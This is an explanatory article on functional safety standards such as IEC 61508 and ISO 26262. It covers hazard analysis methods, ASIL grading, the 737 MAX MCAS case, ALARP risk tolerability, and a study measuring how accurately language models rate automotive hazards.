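# Functional safety standards: how hazard analysis, risk reduction and a prescribed safety plan became evidence of safety, and how far this holds for AI

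## What is functional safety, and what problem was it made to solve?

Functional safety is the part of a system's overall safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2004) gives the example of an electric motor. A heat sensor in the windings that switches the motor off before it overheats provides functional safety. Special insulation that withstands the heat protects against the same danger, but it is not functional safety because it does not respond to an input.

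Engineers use functional safety in chemical plants, railway signalling, factory machinery, medical equipment and cars. IEC publishes the central standard, IEC 61508, and industry committees have adapted it to their own needs. Compliance matters commercially and legally. According to IEC (2022), safety regulators judge accepted good practice by international standards. Lundteigen (2026) notes in *Functional Safety* that in many industries, a company that cannot show evidence of safety is not allowed to sell its product or run its plant.

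### A pressure vessel and the basic terms

Lundteigen, who teaches at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, uses the example of a vessel in a process plant that separates an incoming mixture of gas and liquid. The mixture is explosive if it escapes into the air. Normally, a control system keeps the pressure steady by adjusting an outlet valve. If that valve closes by mistake while the mixture keeps flowing in, the pressure climbs and the vessel may burst.

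Two protections guard against this. An electronic shutdown function measures the pressure and closes the inlet valve when the reading is too high. A mechanical relief valve, which contains no electronics, opens under excess pressure and releases the contents to a flare, which burns them.

The table applies the terms of IEC 61508 to the vessel. The definitions follow the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Indian edition of an international technical report that reproduces them.

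| Term | Meaning | In the vessel example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Physical injury or damage to health, property or the environment | Workers with burns, a wrecked plant |
| Hazard | A potential source of harm | The explosive mixture under pressure |
| Hazardous event | An event that may result in harm | The pressure rises beyond what the vessel can bear |
| Risk | The probability that harm occurs, combined with its severity | How likely an explosion is, and how badly it would hurt people |
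| Equipment under control | The machine, plant or vehicle whose hazards engineers analyse, before they add safety functions | The vessel, without its shutdown function and relief valve |
| Safety function | A function that brings the equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, in the face of a specific hazardous event | Closing the inlet; relieving the pressure |

Engineers leave the protections out of the equipment under control so that they can first estimate the risk of the vessel and its ordinary control system alone. They need that estimate to work out how much risk the safety functions must remove. Fowler (2022), in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*, stresses this point and reads "equipment" broadly, to include traffic along a road or aircraft passing through a block of airspace, provided that it is inherently hazardous.

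In these standards, safety means freedom from risk that is not tolerable, rather than zero risk. Tolerable risk is the level that people accept in a given context. The official texts differ on the basis for that acceptance: IEC refers to the current values of society, and the Bureau of Indian Standards refers to the current state of the art. The difference can matter because the public may still accept a higher level of risk than good engineering can achieve.

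A safety function needs two kinds of requirement. The first states what the function must do, and it comes from the hazard analysis. In IEC's example for another pressure vessel, a valve should open within two seconds when the pressure reaches 2.6 bar. The second states how dependably the function must do it, which engineers derive from a risk assessment and express as one of four safety integrity levels. Both requirements apply to the whole chain from sensor through controller to valve, because the function fails if the inlet valve sticks, even when the controller works perfectly.

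Definitions of functional safety differ in what they cover. The official one covers electrical and electronic safety systems and "other risk reduction measures", which include the relief valve. Lundteigen finds this wording wide and vague, and restricts the term to active safety systems that involve electrical, electronic or programmable technology, which excludes the relief valve. The difference matters little in practice. Engineers count the relief valve's contribution when they work out how much risk reduction the shutdown function still has to achieve, but they must look elsewhere for rules on designing a purely mechanical device.

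The boundary between functional safety and ordinary control also varies by application. The vessel's control system runs all the time and the shutdown function acts only in an emergency, so the two are easy to tell apart. In railway signalling and many machines, safety depends on a control function that operates continuously, so that function also falls within functional safety.

### Where functional safety comes in the order of measures

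Good practice under IEC 61508 is to reduce risk in three steps, in order of priority. Designers first try to make the equipment inherently safe. For the vessel, this could mean walls that withstand the highest pressure the incoming flow can produce. They then add guards and protective devices against the risk that remains, and functional safety belongs to this second step. Finally, they give users information, such as warnings and operating instructions.

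This order makes sense because a thick wall protects people without doing anything, whereas the shutdown function may wait for a year or longer and must then work at once. Functional safety exists largely to establish whether active protections will work when needed. A plant can therefore have excellent safety functions and still be a poor design if a different layout would have removed the hazard. The IEC describes functional safety as only one method of dealing with hazards and puts inherently safe design first.

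Electronic safety functions are used alongside other protections. Lundteigen lists passive barriers, such as dikes and physical separation between dangerous units, and organisational measures, such as evacuation plans and procedures for responding to alarms. All of these protections, including the electronic functions, depend on competent people who know their roles.

### From relays to programmable controllers

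Before the 1980s, engineers built the logic of safety systems from electromechanical relays, which are switches that an electric current opens and closes. A relay circuit that shut the vessel's inlet would have consisted of a few relays and some wiring, and an engineer could trace all of it on a drawing. Then engineers gained industrial programmable controllers, which are small computers that read sensors and operate valves according to a program.

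Lundteigen recounts why many safety professionals doubted that such devices belonged in a safety system. Software was harder to understand and verify than wiring, and a fault in it could lie hidden for years until an unusual operating condition triggered it. It was also easier to change, so an update might introduce a new fault unnoticed. Methods for developing software were immature, and the industry had no agreed best practice for software on which lives depended.

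Programmable controllers still had advantages, and some designs were possible only with computers. A controller can check its own critical components far more often than a maintenance crew can, report faults as they develop, and handle protective logic on a scale that would be nearly impossible with relays.

Early experience gave the doubters some support. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Electrical, Electronic and Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Control Systems* (2011), whose text dates from when IEC 61508 was still a draft, companies had planned the introduction of computer control badly and specified inadequate safety requirements. They had weak procedures for validating software, and their documents did not always match what was in the plant. There was also poor workmanship in installation, and justified concern about the competence of the people involved. Most of these problems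 lay in how organisations specified, built and maintained equipment rather than in the computers themselves, which helps to explain why the eventual remedy was a standard for managing the whole job as well as for designing circuits.

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), saw the need for guidance by 1981, when it issued the booklet *Microprocessors in Industry*. It published fuller guidelines on programmable systems in 1987. Users' responses to these guidelines showed demand for a generic standard (Brazendale, 1995), which led to the draft that became IEC 61508. German and American bodies were working on their own documents in the same period.

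### Random and systematic failures

The engineers' doubts about software rest on a distinction between two kinds of failure. The first, random hardware failure, comes from physical wear or chance. Components degrade at different rates, so nobody can predict when a particular one will fail, but engineers can estimate the average failure rate across many components from data. For example, the electronics of a pressure sensor in the vessel's shutdown function might wear out.

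A systematic failure has a fixed cause, such as a design mistake or a software error. Suppose a programmer sets the shutdown limit higher than the pressure the vessel can bear. The vessel bursts even though nothing has worn out and the controller has followed its program. The failure will recur whenever the same circumstances do. Replacing the controller or adding a backup will not prevent it if the new unit runs the same program. Testing may also miss the error if the testers took the limit from the same faulty specification. Only a change to the design, or to the process that produced it, removes the cause.

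Relay systems could also have systematic faults, such as wiring mistakes. In a simple circuit, however, engineers could work out how each part might fail and what the whole circuit would then do. IEC reserves the term "low complexity" for such systems, for example a few limit switches that cut the power to a motor. With programmable electronics, engineers cannot in practice determine every failure mode or test all possible behaviour, even when the safety function is quite simple, so testing is still necessary but no longer sufficient.

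Software changed the kind of evidence that functional safety relied on. According to IEC, designers in the 1970s concentrated on random hardware failures, but the growing complexity of systems then forced them to pay much more attention to systematic failures. Mean time between failures, a standard measure of reliability, was of limited help because it usually covers only random hardware failures. The ILO Encyclopaedia explains that engineers also had no widely accepted way to calculate the probability that complex software would fail, so they based their confidence in it on procedures and standards for its design, implementation and maintenance.

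An HSE study of 34 incidents involving control systems in chemical plants and machinery gave this shift some empirical support. HSE traced each incident to the stage of work where its primary cause arose. In the figures that IEC reproduces, 44% of the causes lay in the specification, 15% in design and implementation, and 6% in installation and commissioning, so more than 60% were present before the system entered service. If the specification was wrong, the builders may have delivered exactly what the client ordered, and a calculation of hardware reliability would not have revealed the problem.

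The sample has only 34 incidents, so 44% is about 15 of them. It also cannot show how often control systems fail, because it leaves out systems that ran without trouble. It is better evidence about where to look for causes. The analysis dates from 1995, and HSE left it unchanged in *Out of control* (2003), judging that the findings remained valid despite substantial advances in technology.

### IEC 61508 and its family

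IEC published four parts of the standard in 1998 and the other three in 2000, according to the list in its *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2005). A second edition followed in 2010. A third is close to publication, and voting on Part 1 closes on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026).

Part 1 of IEC 61508 contains the general requirements, Part 2 the requirements for hardware and the system as a whole, Part 3 the requirements for software, and Part 4 the definitions. A developer who claims compliance must follow these four parts. Parts 5 to 7 offer guidance on setting safety integrity levels, calculating reliability and choosing techniques, but developers may use other suitable methods. IEC states that the standard does not cover the precautions needed to stop unauthorised people from damaging a safety system, and deliberate attack is largely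 covered by other standards.

The standard has a double use. Manufacturers apply it directly to products, such as sensors and controllers, that they sell to several industries. Committees also use it as the basis for sector standards:

- Process plants have IEC 61511, which owners and engineering companies use to assemble safety systems, mostly from products that already comply with IEC 61508. The vessel would come under this standard.
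- Machinery has IEC 62061. Designers may choose ISO 13849 instead, because it was already in wide use when IEC 62061 appeared.
- European railways have EN 50126 for the overall process, EN 50128 for software and EN 50129 for hardware.
- Cars have ISO 26262.

Fowler argues that some practice in rail and air traffic management has departed from the principles of IEC 61508, because it concentrates on how reliable the safety systems are and pays too little attention to how much risk they remove. A shutdown function could close the inlet every time, and so be perfectly reliable, but close it too slowly to save the vessel.

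The requirements follow a safety lifecycle of 16 phases, from the first concept to decommissioning. In phases 1 to 5, engineers define the equipment under control, analyse its hazards and risks, state the overall safety requirements and divide them among the protections, here the shutdown function and the relief valve. In phases 6 to 8, the team plans how it will install, validate, operate and maintain the system before it builds anything. It then specifies the electronic safety functions in detail (phase 9) and builds them (phase 10), while phase 11 covers other measures such as the relief valve. In phases 12 and 13, the team installs the system and validates it at the plant, confirming that the protections work together as required. Operation and maintenance, phase 14, can last for 10 to 30 years, during which the owner tests the functions and records their failures. Phase 15 covers modifications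 and phase 16 decommissioning. Anyone who modifies the system must return to the phase that the change affects and work forward from there. In HSE's study, changes after commissioning were the primary cause of 20% of the incidents.

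## How are hazards found and ranked before the safety functions are designed?

Engineers analyse hazards in phase 3 of the safety lifecycle, before they design any safety function. This analysis determines which safety functions the equipment gets and how strictly engineers must develop each one. A short list of safety goals at this stage leads to a lot of later work. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, identified seven top-level safety goals and 202 safety requirements in a study of electronic accelerator control in cars.

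Regulations and industry practice may require a safety function regardless of the hazard analysis results. Lundteigen therefore describes the IEC 61508 approach as risk-informed rather than purely risk-based.

### Drawing the boundary

The team begins by drawing a boundary around the equipment under control. If the boundary is too tight, the team may overlook interactions. Lundteigen gives the example of a ship's propeller, whose risks nobody can understand without considering the engine that drives it. A boundary around the entire ship is too wide, because its areas and systems have different hazards. The choice also depends on the kind of hazard. A boundary around a tank and its connecting pipes is sensible for explosive fluids, but for fire it is better to include the whole room and everything in it that could burn.

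NHTSA's *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (2018) analyzes a system that steers a car to keep it in its lane. It includes the driver, the cameras and the controller. It assumes that the steering and brakes work properly, because separate studies covered those, and leaves out cases in which the electronics work but the system misreads the road. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, and its part on the concept phase, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), does not address how well a system performs when nothing is broken, which is a serious gap for machine learning.

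Analysts have to consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. For a washing machine, that includes someone trying to open the door while the drum is turning. Drivers are supposed to watch the road while a lane-centring system steers, but some do not, so NHTSA's analysts rated the hazards of such systems for both attentive and inattentive drivers. They graded an unexpected loss of lane centring ASIL B if the driver was attentive and ASIL D, two grades higher and the strictest, if the driver was not.

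### A hazard and operability study of the pressure vessel

Process engineers use a method called the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which other industries have adapted for software, logistics and vehicles. It usually takes the form of a workshop. A facilitator leads experts in design, operation and maintenance through the drawings of the plant, while a scribe takes notes. The team proceeds as follows:

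1. It divides the plant into sections, known as nodes, and examines them one at a time. The pressure vessel can be one node.
2. It picks a parameter, such as flow, pressure, temperature or level.
3. It combines the parameter with a guideword, such as "no", "more", "less" or "reverse", to find a deviation from normal operation. "Pressure" and "more" give "pressure too high", and "flow" and "reverse" give fluid running backwards.
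4. It discusses what could cause the deviation, what would follow, and which barriers already exist.
5. It estimates frequency and severity, proposes further measures and makes someone responsible for them.

The guidewords lead the team to consider deviations that nobody in the room has experienced. Lundteigen fills in this row for the vessel:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Node | Vessel |
| Parameter and guideword | Pressure, more |
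| Deviation | Pressure too high |
| Cause | The control valve on the outlet closes by mistake |
| Consequence | Excess pressure in the vessel, leading to an explosion |
| Existing barriers | Control system regulating the pressure with the outlet valve; shutdown function closing the inlet; mechanical relief valve |
| Frequency | 5: from once to several times a year |
| Severity | 5: several deaths possible, loss of the whole facility |
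| Further measures | Operator responds to an alarm; team calculates whether more protection is necessary |
| Responsible | Functional safety lead |

This row lists the control system as a barrier, but the control system cannot help here because its own outlet valve causes the problem. The frequency is also ambiguous. Lundteigen defines it as the frequency with the existing barriers in place, but a plant with a working shutdown function and relief valve would explode far less than once a year. The score of 5 makes sense only as the frequency of the valve closing by mistake, which Lundteigen elsewhere assumes is once a year. A team that confuses the two frequencies may count the same barrier twice, first when it scores the frequency and again when it calculates how much more protection the vessel needs.

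A risk matrix combines the two scores. Each company sets its own boundaries, and this matrix is only an illustration. "Conditional" means the company may accept the risk only if reducing it further would cost grossly more than it is worth.

| | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Frequency 4 | Frequency 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Severity 5** | Conditional | Conditional | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable (vessel) |
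| **Severity 4** | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| **Severity 3** | Acceptable | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Unacceptable |
| **Severity 2** | Acceptable | Acceptable | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| **Severity 1** | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Conditional | Conditional |

The vessel is in the worst corner. A shutdown function that makes explosions rarer moves it left, and keeping people away from the vessel moves it down.

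The scores are coarse. On Lundteigen's scale, class 5 typically covers events that happen at least once a year, and class 4 those that happen less than once in ten years. A valve that closes when it shouldn't once every three years fits neither class. The team has to pick one, and for an event of severity 3 in this matrix, the choice determines whether the risk is unacceptable.

### How the car industry ranks hazards

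ISO 26262 uses three ratings. Severity is the harm people would suffer. Exposure is how likely the car is to be in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. Controllability is how well the driver or other people could still avoid the harm.

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
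| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | Medium probability | Difficult to control or uncontrollable |
| 4 | – | High probability | – |

The grade determines how much engineers must do to prevent the malfunction or limit its effects, so it does not depend on how likely the malfunction is.

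A table in the standard converts the ratings into a grade. For classes 1 and above, the grade depends on the sum of the ratings. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A total of 6 or less gives "QM" (quality management), which means the manufacturer's ordinary quality procedures are enough and ISO 26262 adds no safety requirements.

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a case from industrial practice. A car is slowing down from 40 km/h at an urban junction when its drive system produces force that nobody requested. A vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist, is crossing 33 metres ahead. Engineers rated the severity S3, the exposure E4 and the controllability C1. They chose C1 because the driver was already slowing down and had room to react. At 40 km/h, a car takes about three seconds to cover 33 metres. The ratings add up to 3 + 4 + 1 = 8,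 which gives ASIL B.

If the engineers had rated the situation one class rarer, at E3, the grade would have fallen to ASIL A. Because the grade depends on the sum of the three ratings, lowering any one of them by one class has the same effect. Even a potentially fatal event (S3) can get no ASIL if it is rare enough and easy enough to control, such as with ratings of E2 and C1. NHTSA stresses that a low grade does not make such a hazard less severe.

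A malfunction can be harmless in one situation and deadly in another, so analysts rate it in many situations and keep the highest grade. For lane centring, NHTSA used 48 situations that differed in speed, road type, whether the driver was manoeuvring and whether pedestrians were present.

The way analysts describe driving situations affects the result. The Federal Transit Administration's *Hazard and Safety Analysis of Automated Transit Bus Applications* warns against too much detail. A wet junction at night, on a steep hill, with a cyclist alongside, is a very rare combination, so its exposure rating is low. A team that divided ordinary driving into enough such situations could give each one a low rating.

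The same malfunction can also get different grades in different systems. The Federal Transit Administration rated excessive propulsion ASIL C in adaptive cruise control, where a bus could hit someone at more than 30 miles per hour, and ASIL A in automated parking, where speeds are low and the operator has more time to react. It generally assumed that hazards were more controllable in buses than in cars because bus drivers are trained. The analysts wanted to compare their grades with those for similar systems in cars, but most car makers keep theirs private for competitive and legal reasons, so outsiders have little chance to check them.

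### What happens when the ranking is wrong

Later steps cannot reliably correct a mistake in the hazard analysis. The requirements come from the ranked list of hazards, so a product can pass every test and still lack protection against a hazard that the analysts overlooked or ranked too low. Analysts also cannot promise a complete list. NHTSA says its own list of malfunctions is not exhaustive and depends on how analysts define the system, interpret the guidewords and use their judgement.

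In the well-documented case of the 737 MAX, Boeing identified a hazard but ranked it too low. Aviation has its own rules, but manufacturers follow a similar sequence: they list hazardous failures, classify them by severity and design the aircraft accordingly.

The MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, and they tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) was already high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. When a sensor measured a high angle in manual flight with the flaps retracted, MCAS moved the stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later. MCAS needed a high reading from only one of the two sensors, so a single faulty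 sensor could activate it.

Boeing had considered this kind of event. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, Boeing's hazard assessment included MCAS activating when it should not and moving the stabiliser as far as MCAS was permitted to. Boeing classified this hazard as "major", a class below "hazardous" and "catastrophic" that covers effects such as reduced control and a heavier crew workload. Boeing revised MCAS in 2016, had pilots evaluate the hazard again in a simulator, and left the class unchanged.

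The classification depended on four assumptions about pilots:

- They would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it with normal use of the controls, without a specific procedure.
- They would not need exceptional skill or strength.
- They would act immediately to relieve the extra force on the controls.
- They would follow the procedures that they had memorised in training.

Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. Boeing also had pilots assess the hazard in a simulator, but the simulation produced only the stabiliser movement and not the sensor fault that might cause it. On a real flight, a false angle reading can also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings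 disagree. The pilots in the simulator did not face these distractions.

The class of a hazard determines the requirements for equipment, crew procedures and training. Boeing therefore had to show that the systems supporting MCAS met the requirements for a "major" hazard, not the stricter ones for a higher class. The FAA approved the assumptions about pilots.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with its left sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than its right. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The crew fully countered all but the last few movements, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. After several nose-down movements, they used the cutout switches, which disconnect the electric motor that moves the stabiliser,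 and landed safely.

On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 read about 59 degrees higher than the right one. The crew appear to have used the cutout switches, but the aircraft was already badly out of balance, and they had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. Flight data suggest the switches were no longer in the cutout position about half a minute before impact. MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

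The NTSB concluded from preliminary accident reports that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots' responses. In ISO 26262 terms, Boeing had misjudged controllability. The FAA did not catch this mistake during approval because its guidance let manufacturers make assumptions about pilots' responses without clear direction on multiple alerts. A joint FAA and industry study had already found in 2002 that there were no methods for estimating how likely people were to make errors when operating a particular design.

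### Hazards without a broken part

HAZOP starts with a deviation from what a system should do. Accidents can also happen when every part works as intended but the parts interact badly. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find such cases. It treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts first decide which losses to prevent, such as a crash, and which hazards could lead to them. They then draw the system as a set of controllers, including people, that give commands and receive feedback.

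The analysts consider how each command could be unsafe. A controller might fail to give a necessary command, give one in the wrong situation, give it too early or too late, or stop it too soon or too late. Finally, they look for causes, which include misleading feedback and a controller's inaccurate model of the situation as well as broken parts.

Some lane-centring systems, for example, switch themselves off when they detect that the driver is not paying attention. Designers intend this as a precaution, but it can leave the steering to someone who is not watching the road, so that for a moment nobody is steering even though no part has failed.

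Two US government projects used HAZOP and STPA side by side:

| | Lane centring in cars (NHTSA) | Driving automation in buses (Federal Transit Administration) |
|---|---|---|
| HAZOP: functions examined | 24 | 55 |
| HAZOP: malfunctions that could lead to a hazard | 113 | 235 |
| STPA: commands examined | 6 | 59 |
| STPA: unsafe commands found | 48 | 476 |
| Hazards on the combined list | 5 | 18 |

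In the car study, STPA identified one hazard that HAZOP had not, in which neither the driver nor the system is steering. The analysts then placed it under an existing hazard, the improper transfer of control between driver and system, so STPA added nothing to the final list. It did give a more detailed account of how the hazards could arise. In the bus study, it led to 694 possible causal scenarios. Neither study is a clean comparison of the methods, because each project combined the results, and ideas from one analysis may have influenced the other.

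The main objection to STPA is the amount of work. Each command may be safe in one context and unsafe in another, so analysts must list combinations of circumstances. The Federal Transit Administration warns that too many combinations can become unmanageable. NHTSA used an algorithm to merge overlapping statements. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) reports that there is also little software to help, largely because the method is new. STPA does not rank what it finds, so the analysts in both government projects then used the ratings of ISO 26262.

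STPA might have helped with MCAS, because analysts using it would have treated the pilots as controllers and examined the alerts as part of their feedback. This is easy to see in hindsight, but Boeing's analysts would still have had to think of the false sensor reading and all the alerts that came with it.

### Can language models do the analysis?

Hazard analysis involves a lot of structured writing, so it is an obvious task for large language models. The 2025 framework uses one to help analysts complete an STPA and trace how its parts are connected. It also describes LASAR, an earlier tool for car hazards that proposes and explains severity, exposure and controllability ratings. Safety engineers found LASAR useful in a small case study, but their approval does not show how often its ratings were correct.

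Wu and colleagues measured this on a much larger scale. They collected 3,000 cases from hazard analyses that certified engineers had done in industry. All the cases concerned one malfunction, unintended drive force, in different traffic situations. Two engineers reviewed each case and agreed on about 90% of the entries, and a senior colleague settled the rest. The researchers then tested nine language models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 1,000 of the cases. Each model received three solved examples with every case. In a second round, it also had to write out its reasoning before answering.

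The models first had to describe the hazardous event, the hazard and the people at risk. Another language model scored their answers from 0 to 1 by comparing them with the engineers' answers. Its scores agreed well with those of certified engineers on a sample of 180 answers. Without written reasoning, every model scored above 0.95 for identifying the people at risk. But the best score for the chain of causes behind the hazardous event was only 0.200, which fits poorly with the paper's conclusion that models often produce plausible accounts of hazards.

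The low score may be partly due to the test. In one of the paper's examples of an error, the model does not mention that the road runs downhill, but neither does the scenario as printed. If many cases have such gaps, the models were scored partly on information they never had.

The models then rated each case. The main measure was macro-F1, which combines how many cases of each grade a model finds with how often it is right when it assigns that grade. It gives rare grades as much weight as common ones, and a perfect score is 1. GPT-5.5 scored highest on ASILs, at 0.261, and graded 41.5% of cases correctly. A few simple rules based on speed, weather and the type of road user scored 0.171, which was better than 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. Newer models may do better, and the results cover only one malfunction.

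When the models wrote out their reasoning, they more often made the most dangerous kind of error, which was to mark a case with a real ASIL as QM. Across all nine models, the share of ASIL cases marked as QM rose from 14.9% to 41.0%. For ASIL C, the highest grade in the data, it rose from 10.8% to 39.2%. An engineer who accepted these answers would have applied no ISO 26262 requirements to those hazards.

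The models also overestimated risk. In the junction case, one model rated the controllability C3 where the engineers had chosen C1, apparently because it overlooked how much room the driver had to react. That raised the grade from B to D and would have led to unnecessary work. Wu and colleagues consider the models better suited to exploring hazards and helping with documentation than to assessing risk on their own, and they list controllability among the points experts should check most closely.

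## How much risk reduction is enough?

Once the team has ranked the hazards, someone has to decide how much of each risk is tolerable, since every added protection costs money and none removes the risk completely. Engineers cannot decide this on engineering grounds alone. According to Lundteigen, authorities, companies or society may set the tolerable level, and whoever sets it implicitly accepts that some people will occasionally be hurt or killed.

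The tolerable level of risk can be the yearly chance that one particular person dies, the number of deaths expected in 100 million hours of exposure, or the highest frequency at which a company will tolerate a certain event. The offshore oil and gas industry often uses a frequency. It tolerates the loss of a main safety function, such as the escape routes or the control room, no more than once in 10,000 years. Many different events could cause that loss, so the limit for each one is typically ten times stricter. A company that instead applied the full limit to each of twenty hazards could end up with twenty times the risk it meant to accept.

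### The British rule and its origin in a coal mine

British law requires companies to reduce many risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Barbados Labour Department's *Reasonably Practicable* describes the leading case, in which a section of mine roadway collapsed on a Mr Edwards as he walked along it and killed him. His widow sued the National Coal Board, which argued that shoring up the roadway would have been prohibitively expensive.

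The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of mine roads secure. CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a case summary by a British legal charity, explains that an owner could escape liability only by proving that this was not reasonably practicable. In 1949 the Court of Appeal held that, to prove this, the owner had to weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble, and show a "gross disproportion" between them. The National Coal Board, which owned the mine, lost because it had not shown this.

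The judgment put the burden of proof on the company. It also means a company must adopt a safety measure even if it costs somewhat more than the benefit is worth. HSE uses the same test to interpret the main British safety statute, the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable".

Under HSE's guidance to its inspectors, a company's ability to pay doesn't affect how far it must reduce risk. When several options pass the test, the company must take the one that leaves the least risk, even if a slightly less safe one is much cheaper. An old plant may lawfully remain more dangerous than a new one, because adding protection later usually costs more and the plant has fewer years left to benefit from it.

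Usually nobody does an explicit calculation. Inspectors compare what a company does with recognised good practice, assuming that whoever established the practice has already weighed the risks and costs. HSE treats IEC standards as a possible source of good practice. Explicit calculations are used when no established practice settles the matter, which happens more often at large, hazardous sites.

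### Three regions and their limits

HSE first set out a scheme of three regions of risk for nuclear power stations. The 1992 version, now on the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) website, was a plain account for the general public and warned that other industries need not use precisely the same limits. In 2001, HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extended the scheme to workplace risks in general.

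| Region | How HSE treats the risk | Guideline for a person's yearly chance of death |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | The company must reduce it or stop the activity, whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers; above 1 in 10,000 for the public |
| Tolerable | People put up with it for the sake of the benefits, provided that the company keeps it ALARP | Between the upper and lower limits |
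| Broadly acceptable | Comparable with risks that people regard as trivial in daily life | Below 1 in 1,000,000 for both |

In Lundteigen's summary, companies need not reduce a risk in the lowest region any further. HSE is slightly stricter. It does not usually press for further reduction there, but companies still have a legal duty to adopt any reasonably practicable measure.

The lower limit is tiny compared with a person's yearly chance of dying from any cause, which averages about 1 in 100 over a lifetime. The upper limit excludes very little. In 1999/2000, the yearly death rate was about 1 in 21,000 in construction and 1 in 13,000 in farming, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing), both below the limit. HSE says the upper limits "rarely bite", so whether a risk is acceptable usually depends on the ALARP test, which applies in the wide region between the two limits.

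HSE has a separate limit for disasters, because people object more to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each. At a major industrial site, HSE regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is estimated to happen more than once in 5,000 years.

Companies have widely adopted these figures, though HSE describes them as guidelines to interpret with common sense. Consultants such as Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues have complained about the results (*Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*).

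### A decision about the pressure vessel

Suppose that, even with its shutdown function and relief valve, the vessel would burst about once in 1,000 years. Ten workers take turns so that two are always beside it, and a burst would kill both. An improvement that costs £300,000 over the plant's remaining 25 years would cut the frequency to once in 10,000 years. Does the law require the improvement?

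To compare the cost with the benefit, analysts need a value for preventing a death. In 2001 HSE used about £1 million, a figure taken from road scheme appraisals. It stressed that this is not the worth of a real person's life or the compensation for losing it. Prices in Britain have roughly doubled since, so £2 million is a fair round figure today.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Explosions prevented per year | 0.001 − 0.0001 | 0.0009 |
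| Explosions prevented in 25 years | 0.0009 × 25 | 0.0225 |
| Deaths prevented | 0.0225 × 2 | 0.045 |
| Value of preventing them | 0.045 × £2 million | £90,000 |
| Cost divided by value | £300,000 ÷ £90,000 | 3.3 |

The improvement would fail a comparison that weighed costs and benefits equally. Under ALARP, the company may refuse it only if a ratio of 3.3 is grossly disproportionate. HSE has never published a formula for gross disproportion, but it holds that the acceptable ratio should rise with the risk. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), a review for the British government, reports that the nuclear industry uses a factor of about 10 near the unacceptable region and 1 near the broadly acceptable one. Each worker at the vessel spends a fifth of the time beside it, which gives them a yearly chance of death of 1 in 5,000. That is much closer to the upper limit than to the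 lower one, so the company would struggle to defend a refusal.

The calculation also leaves out the company's own gains from a safety measure, which can make a worthwhile measure look too expensive. HSE expects companies to subtract these gains from the measure's cost. If an explosion would destroy equipment worth £20 million, the improvement saves an average of 0.0225 × £20 million, or £450,000, which covers its cost even without putting a value on the lives it might save.

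### The dispute over gross disproportion

The gross disproportion test is being challenged in Britain. In 2011, Lord Mance, a Supreme Court judge, called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss" on the wording of the statute. Lawyers disagree about whether his remark binds other courts. Fingleton proposed replacing the test with one of plain proportionality, which would weigh the hazard, its likelihood and its scale against cost, time and difficulty, and consider whether a measure might prevent a desirable activity. The lawyer Nail (2025) pointed out in *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk* that a change to the 1974 Act could affect much more than nuclear power.

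Fingleton mainly complains that small tolerable risks have turned into expensive targets. ONR starts from HSE's lower limit of one death in a million per year and assumes that each sievert of radiation adds a 5% risk of death, even at very low doses. Dividing one in a million by 5% gives an objective of 0.02 millisieverts a year for people outside a nuclear site. The average person in Britain receives about 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources, 130 times as much.

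ONR uses this figure to tell inspectors when further scrutiny is no longer worthwhile, but according to the Fingleton review, companies and regulators treat it as a target. In one case, reactor developers added expensive air filters that cut the dose from emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal limit. The review's remit was to make nuclear projects faster and cheaper without compromising safety. It does not directly cite the evidence behind its case studies, so outsiders cannot easily check them, though they can check the dose calculation, which is simple arithmetic from published figures.

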